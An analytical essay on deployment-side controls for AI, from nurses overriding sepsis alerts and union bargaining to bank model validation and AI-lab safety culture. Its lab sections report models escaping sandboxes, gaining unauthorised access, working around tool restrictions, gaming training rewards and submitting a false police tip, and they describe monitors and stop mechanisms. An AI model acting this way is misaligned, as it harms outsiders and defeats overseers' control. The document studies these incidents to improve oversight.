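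Tech Policy Press, however, describes that union as far more adversarial towards AI than most American unions, many of which want workers involved in deployment but do not reject the technology. The demand for the power to override AI is more widely shared. The American Nurses Association, a professional body, also wants nurses to have final authority over care decisions, according to HIT Consultant. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, to which the association belongs, is nevertheless enthusiastic about sepsis alerts. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he gave the example of a heart rate rising gradually from 87 to 125 over six hours, a trend that software can connect with a patient's notes and medical history.

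### Bargaining over AI at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated an AI agreement in 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. Researchers sat in on the talks, which took more than 150 hours. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) records what each side wanted, and the agreed text is public as *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025).

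| Issue | Union representatives | Managers | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff become involved | At "inception", when someone first defines the problem | In some cases, no earlier than planning for implementation | Staff input during a technology's life, which "may include" identifying the problem |
| Rejecting an AI recommendation | Protect the judgement of all staff, including those without a professional licence | Licensing law already makes clinicians responsible for decisions | "Human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate" |
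| A list of the AI tools in use | Wanted a comprehensive one | Might not be feasible | No list, but a joint task force can discuss current technology |

The disagreement was between frontline users and a deployer, and no AI company took part. The deployer resisted some of the deployment-side controls because its managers wanted to adopt new tools quickly and doubted that busy union representatives could assess unfamiliar technology in time. One manager expected a promise of involvement at "inception" to cause endless grievances, because nobody could say exactly when an idea begins. The union side replied that delays came from leaving staff out, since faults then emerged only after the organisation had bought the tool.

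The dispute over the list also matters for safety, because an organisation that can't list its AI tools can't be sure that anyone is monitoring all of them. Kochan and colleagues attribute the managers' reluctance partly to Kaiser's decentralised structure, in which different regions and units buy their own technology.

The agreed text is weaker than the unions' demands. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves open who decides when a worker may intervene. The task force has five members from each side and makes recommendations, but it cannot block a purchase. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but it does not need their consent. The text also does not require Kaiser to test a tool on its own patients or track the tool's errors.

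AI was apparently not the hardest issue. The parties settled the AI text in August 2025, but the full contracts took until April 2026 and involved two work stoppages, including a five-week strike, according to Maui Now. Kaiser's partnership with its unions dates to 1997, so other hospitals may find even this much agreement difficult. The study is favourable to the result, but Kochan was not a complete outsider, as he had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers before the talks.

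### A sepsis flag for a dialysis patient

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the best-known recent case of a nurse overriding an AI alert. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

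Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could have ended up in her lungs. Hart objected to giving it. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

The flag may have been correct, since low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis, but the article does not report whether the woman had it. The danger came from a protocol that turned the flag into an order for fluids without accounting for her kidneys, so a more accurate model would not have removed the danger. The hospital could have written an exception for dialysis patients into the protocol, or the software's builder could have displayed her dialysis status beside the alert. The override protected her, but Hart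 needed a doctor within earshot. A clause like Montefiore's would have given the refusal some backing.

A spokesperson for the hospital described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" staff judgement but would not discuss the case, so the story rests on Hart's account of something that happened a few years earlier. Magazines are also more likely to hear about cases like Hart's than about cases where the AI was right. Clinicians do sometimes reject good advice, but a nurse who ignored a correct alert and harmed a patient would have little reason to tell a reporter.

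Two other disputes in the article show how much the employers' replies differed from the nurses' accounts. At UC Davis Health, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative, found that a chest sensor called BioButton produced vague alerts and did not measure the early signs of a stroke. The hospital dropped it after a pilot of about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The hospital and Beebe had reached much the same conclusion, and the pilot had served as local validation.

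Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser, estimated that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools. These statements could both be true, since an alert that is right half the time has far fewer false alarms for each true one than Epic's first sepsis model had at Michigan. Mitchell also objected to the hospital policy, which requires bedside staff to check every alert, even if that means leaving a patient already known to be at high risk. Epic told the magazine that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model and that it had released a second version.

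### The AI Now report

The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry, made a broader case in November 2026 in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). Wells and Park compiled an inventory of AI tools that nurses encounter from focus groups with nurses and a review of industry and news sources, and revised it after a workshop. They then examined three products: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals are introducing AI in a "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert" way, and that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test of whether a tool works.

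Timpani, an AI scheduling tool used by the hospital company HCA, shows why the narrow test can fail. Nurses said it scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff, according to 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report. Twenter (2026), in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*, had reported similar complaints from several HCA sites. If a scheduling system leaves a ward short of staff, nurses have less time to question the other alerts they receive.

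Focus groups are a good way to discover such problems but can't show how often they occur. The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. Wells and Park built the character from real nurses' experiences, but a composite can include more problems than any one nurse would meet in a shift.

The same few sources also appear repeatedly in this debate. Wells and Park cite the National Nurses United survey and the *Scientific American* article to support the claim that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. The AI Incident Database's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) records the dialysis case with that article as its only source. Beebe appears again in the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, describing false alarms.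 Counting these publications as separate evidence would overstate how much is known.

### What US rules made vendors disclose

Nurses' contracts bind hospitals, but a hospital can validate an alert properly only if its builder explains how it was made and tested. The US health department's office for health information technology addressed this in a rule known as HTI-1, published in January 2024. The office certifies electronic health record software, and most hospitals use certified products. From January 2025 the rule required vendors to make 31 items of information available to users about each predictive tool they supplied with that software. The items included:

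- the tool's intended use, and uses the vendor warned against
- the data behind it, and the steps taken to make it fair
- its measured performance, and any validation by outsiders
- the plans for monitoring and updating it.

Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of these tools and publish a summary of how they did so. The rule set no minimum accuracy and did not require hospitals to act on what they learned. Like the EU AI Act, it relied on the builder's documentation to support the deployer's checks.

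The draft rule would also have covered other companies' tools that connected to a vendor's record system, whereas the final rule covered only tools the vendor itself supplied. This limit is reasonable, since a vendor may know little about how another company trained its model. But it left hospitals to get that information themselves.

In December 2025 the same office proposed to remove the disclosure requirements, which it called "model cards", as part of a wider plan to cut the burden of certification. The public had until the end of February 2026 to comment. Without the requirements, a hospital could still demand the information in its purchase contract. A large hospital group with its own data scientists would know what to ask for and might have enough buying power to get it, but an independent hospital might lack both the expertise and the buying power.

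Some people on the builders' side have acknowledged this problem. *Providers, vendors building health AI have 'shared responsibility' to ensure safe adoption* (Fierce Healthcare, 2024) covers an industry forum held that year. At the forum, Sonya Makhni of Mayo Clinic Platform, which works with companies developing medical AI, described hospitals that had no data scientist to tell them what to look for. She thought developers should often do the work of supporting these hospitals. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the software company Wolters Kluwer Health, said that complying with regulation was not enough and that some sepsis algorithms already in use had performed poorly and presumably harmed patients.

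Speakers at a trade event have an incentive to sound responsible, and Bonis was criticising other companies' products. But Bonis did describe a specific safeguard. Wolters Kluwer builds "speed bumps" into its software, such as asking whether the patient is pregnant before recommending a treatment. A similar question about dialysis, asked before a sepsis protocol called for fluids, might have prevented the argument in Nevada.

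The AI Now Institute argues that voluntary standards have not filled the gap. It says the Coalition for Health AI, in which technology firms and hospital systems were to develop ways of evaluating AI together, failed to produce independent benchmarks and changed direction after three years. Goettl objected to who takes part in development, saying that some AI companies have a chief medical officer or other physicians on staff but no nurses.

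### Model risk management in banks

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk management that did not leave validation to builders' goodwill. The guidance predates generative AI and was written for statistical models such as credit scores. Its central idea is *effective challenge*, meaning critical review by people who understand the model well enough to find its faults, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed.

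The guidance divides validation into three kinds of work. First, reviewers examine a model's design, data and assumptions, normally before the bank relies on it. The bank then monitors whether the model still works as customers and markets change. Finally, reviewers compare its predictions with what happened, for example by checking how many borrowers in each risk band defaulted. Reviewers need explicit authority to challenge the model's developers and users and to take problems to senior managers, who can restrict the model's use until the model is fixed.

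Buying a model doesn't remove these duties. The bank should ask the supplier for evidence of how it developed and tested the model, check the results on the bank's own customers, and plan for the supplier withdrawing the product. A hospital that followed the same approach would have tested Epic's first sepsis model before nurses received any alerts.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has its own principles, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These banks must keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, have independent staff validate them and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Kaiser's managers thought such an inventory might not be feasible for AI.

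Model risk management shows that deployment-side controls are not always the weaker party's request. A bank's model developers may find validation tiresome, but their opinion of it matters less because bank regulators expect it. This gives power to specialist validators, however, rather than to loan officers or fraud analysts. The 2011 guidance encourages criticism from a model's users but states that it tends to be one-sided, since users focus on what affects their own results and are less likely to question an error that benefits them.

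The guidance also treats overrides as evidence about the model. If staff override it often, or if their overrides consistently improve its results, the bank may need to rebuild it. Montefiore's clause protects the nurse who rejects a recommendation, but a hospital would also need to review those rejections and report them to the builder to prevent the next nurse from getting the same bad advice.

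Reviewers with formal authority can still yield to pressure. In January 2012, less than a year after the US guidance appeared, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new model for measuring risk in one of its trading units. Staff ran it by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, mostly for reasons other than the formula. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the trading unit wanted approval, and that they may have missed flaws as a result.

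Generative AI is as hard for banks to check as for hospitals, and if the supplier updates the model, last month's test results may no longer apply.

UK regulators consulted financial firms about AI in 2022 and 2023, before most of the firms had much experience with generative systems. Respondents generally considered the proposed model risk principles adequate for AI, with some clarification, but many wanted more guidance on models and data from outside suppliers.

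## What the gap implies for safety culture inside AI labs

JPMorgan's apparently hurried model review suggests that whether people use their authority to hold something back depends largely on *safety culture*, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. At an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains large general-purpose models, those goals include releasing a model before a rival does. If lab staff give deployment-side controls too little weight, it should show in which problems they report, whom they listen to and what work they are willing to delay.

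### How other industries measure it

The term "safety culture" spread after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement defines it as the values and behaviours that come from a shared commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". To assess a plant, reviewers typically survey and interview staff, watch them work and read the plant's fault records. They look for differences between what managers say comes first and what happens when a repair would delay a restart.

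Aviation relies heavily on reports from frontline staff. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes names from the reports, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. These protections give pilots a reason to report near misses that nobody else noticed.

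Many hospitals use a staff questionnaire from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). It covers whether staff speak up about unsafe care, whether the hospital holds mistakes against them, how often they report a mistake that someone caught before it reached the patient, and how many incidents they reported in the past year. The number of incidents reported is hard to interpret alone, because a ward with few reports may be safe or its nurses may be afraid to report. Knowing what managers did about the reports they received helps to interpret it.

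The same approach suggests asking whether a lab learns of its incidents, who can stop a release, whether any of its staff know users' work, and whether deployers' experience changes the product. A lab's published policies give only part of the answer. Lab staff already said they strongly supported monitoring and incident reporting in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey, so what labs did when a safeguard failed or caused delay is better evidence. There is a good deal of such evidence from 2026.

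### When a lab deploys its own model

Labs use their own models to write code, do research and run tests, so they are deployers as well as builders, and their staff are frontline users. Even a test is a kind of deployment if the model can reach real computer systems.

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had begun looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. An outside partner had built the tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

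This is Hollnagel's gap between work as imagined and work as done, since the instructions described the test as its designers pictured it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong. Testers should also check that each challenge can be solved, because a model that finds that its target is offline will often look for another way to finish and may go outside the test.

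Anthropic had already invested in deployment-side controls. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it was monitoring its internal coding agents. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its controls were therefore stronger when its own staff used the model than when a partner did. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed similarly saw their responsibility as limited to their own part of the work.

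Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some valid alerts as false alarms, a problem a ward manager would recognise. The alerts came from automated monitors that check reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The monitors had flagged tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and these tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert and trying to make the monitors more precise. It doesn't report how many dismissals were wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers were careless or were coping with a large number of poor alerts.

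Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time. That setting exposed outsiders to the risk, but the institute's staff also reported what happened, and it has since changed the practice.

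### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases from the lab's own work. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

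In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A detective would have considered a false tip destructive, but the model had to work that out for itself.

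The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. If those dates are right, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it came from weak monitoring rather than reluctance to report, and a faster disclosure policy would have saved about a week.

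The police could not have reported the incident, because they did not know about it. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They also did not use Claude, so a lab that relies on customers' complaints would not have heard from them. Somebody has to watch for harm to non-users, and in this case only Anthropic had the logs.

Anthropic and the police also judged the incident differently. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, which is accurate for a tip that no detective read. The police spoke of "real victims, grieving families" and of investigators working on the cases. Aviation safety staff would probably treat the tip as a near miss, worth studying because the outcome depended on a spam filter. Anthropic did publish the case and switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a more serious response than readers might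 expect from the word "minimal".

### Who can stop the work

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. Senior managers make the final decision and can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The advisers therefore can't stop a release on their own, and they lack the regulatory backing that a bank's independent validators have.

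Labs have stopped work several times, though mostly training and testing rather than releases. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's caution. Its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its next model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the framework seems to have influenced what the company did.

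Before any incident became public, Anthropic made some decisions that slowed its work. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for repair. Anthropic defines pacing within a company as decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which is close to the nuclear regulator's idea of safety culture. The company described these decisions after the summer's incidents, when it had reason to show that it had been careful. They still count for more than a statement of values would, because each one delayed work.

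There is also evidence of pressure in the other direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, replied that automation had allowed "a good balance". Software can run more tests in less time, but it doesn't shorten the weeks a hospital may need to learn how its staff use a model.

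None of these cases shows whether an ordinary employee could stop anything. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (September 2026) linked OpenAI's new caution to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. At Anthropic, many employees and some senior leaders signed a letter asking for industry-wide coordination on the pace of development. Staff who sign such a letter evidently feel able to speak, while a resignation may mean that someone spoke up without effect. Letters and resignations cannot replace the hospital questionnaire, which goes to everyone, including those who keep quiet.

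### Safety cases, reviews and auditors

OpenAI has since described a more formal process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which covers research, use by its own staff, and release. A model needs a review before staff can use it and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) explains. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

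The process includes *safety cases*, a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. For example, a lab might claim that a model in training cannot harm anyone outside the company. It would argue that the model has no internet connection, that a monitor would notice if it gained one, and that staff could then stop it. Each step needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts to escape or timed tests of the stop order, and a reviewer can challenge any step. An agent can issue many commands in 35 seconds, so the stop order protects well only if the earlier barriers usually hold.

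OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because new abilities emerge as models improve. The November account therefore describes a method the company is still developing. The evidence that the company puts it into practice is a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

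Staff use before release could work like a hospital pilot, since employees find the model's faults in real work before customers do. But OpenAI's employees mostly write software, do research and run a company, so they may learn a lot about how a coding agent fails and very little about how a nurse would use the same model on a night shift. A safety case about containment during training wouldn't cover the nurse's use either.

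Outside auditors may soon examine such claims. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

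Anthropic's experience suggests that outside review can help even before the reviewer has read anything. Its first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It could have run the larger search in July, but settled for a narrower one because it wanted to disclose quickly.

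### What benchmark developers hear from the field

Many of the safety scores that labs and researchers publish come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university, between November 2025 and January 2026. The interviews covered benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

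The developers had hoped that people would use benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One developer who published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference never learned whether other developers had adopted it. This developer had planned to keep improving it but gave up for lack of feedback. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark.

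Fixed questions can go out of date quickly. The developer who did make updates gave the example of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. This advice has recently become common online, and an older test of harmful advice would not include it. Published questions also end up in training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. This developer gives each dataset an estimated expiry date.

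Experts may not agree on the right answers. The developer of the mental health benchmark held repeated training sessions and group discussions because psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. Another developer did not see such disagreement as a fault, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean little in another. On that view, a single safety score hides differences that a local deployer needs to know about.

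The industry participants evaluated deployed systems using user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, rather than published benchmarks. One feared that benchmarks give model developers "a false sense" of safety, and another saw some of them as public relations. These builders trusted evidence from use more than standard tests before release, contrary to the usual complaint about builders.

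Li and colleagues found their participants through professional networks and social media, so five volunteers can't show what most lab staff think. People also like to appear competent when they describe their own work. These builders learned about use mainly from logs and feedback, which can leave out what a deployer knows. A log may contain a nurse's question and the model's answer, but not that the nurse asked because the only pharmacist on duty was busy. Li and colleagues recommend that a third party, such as the US standards institute NIST, collect feedback on benchmarks and pass it to the benchmarks' developers.

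Labs do bring in outside knowledge before release. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o in 2024 with more than 100 outside experts from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. Such a group could find many faults that the company's own staff would miss. But an expert trying to provoke a bad answer is not using the system as a loan officer with forty applications to clear would. After release, user feedback can start an incident investigation, as can employees and automated monitoring, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. How often user feedback has started one would be a better measure of learning from the field than the existence of the channel.

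### Should labs give deployers' knowledge more weight?

One argument for leaving some safeguards to deployers is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for a lab's staff to foresee them all. Epic's staff, by contrast, know that their sepsis model will run in a hospital. Deployers know which mistakes matter in their own work and which ones their staff would catch. They can also protect people from faults that the lab hasn't fixed, or from faults in another company's model.

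Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't depend on every builder to align its model (make it act as intended), or on keeping strong models away from people who would misuse them. Kapoor and his colleagues favour many kinds of defence besides alignment, and regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected.

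The false tip is a small example of resilience. Anthropic's instructions and monitoring both failed, but a spam filter at the receiving end kept the tip from the detectives. A police department that checks tips before acting on them has some protection against false tips from any lab's models, and from people. However, a stricter filter could also discard a real witness's tip. Kapoor and colleagues set out their position on resilience to introduce a new research organisation, so it is a research agenda and does not measure how much harm resilience prevents.

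OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also spreads responsibility widely, asking governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That is sensible for cybersecurity, where one weak system can endanger others. It would also leave deployers paying for defences against risks that labs create, as the theory of incentives and blame would predict. But the requirement covers developers too, and the same document describes how OpenAI's own models got past the controls meant to isolate them.

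People who worry about rare, severe harms can reasonably reply that most frontline users will never see one. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every million uses, and a hospital uses it 10,000 times a year. The hospital has about a 1% chance of seeing the error in any year, so its staff could sincerely report that the model is safe. Across 1,000 such hospitals there would be about 10 errors a year, but only an organisation that pooled their records would recognise a pattern. For a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack, even one case would be too many, so safeguards can't wait for incidents to learn from. Deployers also can't be relied on to report such an attack, because the deployer may be the attacker.

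For these harms, safety has to depend more on builder-side safeguards such as refusals, secure training and tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's summer incidents support part of this argument. The company's published assessments of earlier models had already described the two tendencies behind the incidents: explaining away evidence that a test was real, and taking harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Hospitals and banks had no means of discovering these tendencies.

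But the reply doesn't justify ignoring what happens in use. Anthropic knew about the tendencies and still had incidents, because the connection was open when everyone thought it was closed. Some of the strongest protections against severe misuse also work during deployment, such as the software that checks Claude's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited hacking. A lab runs these controls, so the choice is often between lab-run and customer-run controls. People will notice the pattern in the example's ten errors only if hospitals recognise and report the errors, or if the lab finds them in its own logs.

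### How far the hospital evidence transfers

Most of the evidence on builders and frontline users comes from medical software, which differs from a frontier lab's products in several ways.

| Finding in hospitals | Reason to expect it at labs | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model did worse in Michigan's test than in its builder's | Benchmarks also leave out local conditions and become outdated | A lab that hosts its model can search records of real use and correct it for everyone |
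| Google's researchers did not foresee the effects of poor light and slow connections in Thai clinics | A lab has far more kinds of workplace to imagine | For coding agents, many lab staff do the same job as their customers |
| Nurses dismissed most alerts from an early warning system at Duke | Anthropic's reviewers dismissed valid flags | A lab can have software block an action before a person has to judge it |
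| Epic's second model, trained on each hospital's own records, outperformed the first | Deployers can test a general model on their own cases | Nobody has local records of a catastrophe that has never happened |

Local validation, where customers test a model on their own data, transfers best to general-purpose models. A bank that wants a model to summarise complaints can test it on last year's complaints, regardless of the lab's benchmark results. The lab can help by describing what it tested and by warning customers before it changes the model. Epic's customers needed similar help, but an AI lab may update its model many times a year.

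Duke's close contact between builders and nurses would be much harder to copy. A lab could send researchers to a few hospitals, banks and software companies, but it can't visit every customer. It would learn most by visiting the places where its records are least informative. A coding agent's failure often leaves a trace in the code or logs, but a misleading answer about a drug dose may harm a patient days later in a hospital ward, where the lab can't see it.

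The hospital findings apply least to loss of control over a model and to deliberate large-scale misuse. Sepsis alert systems don't try to get around their restrictions, so research on nurses and alarms offers little guidance on containing a system that does. It is more useful for the people who supervise such a system. Anthropic's reviewers had to decide which of many automated flags deserved attention, and a lab could measure their work the way a hospital should measure responses to alerts, by checking what happened after each dismissed flag.
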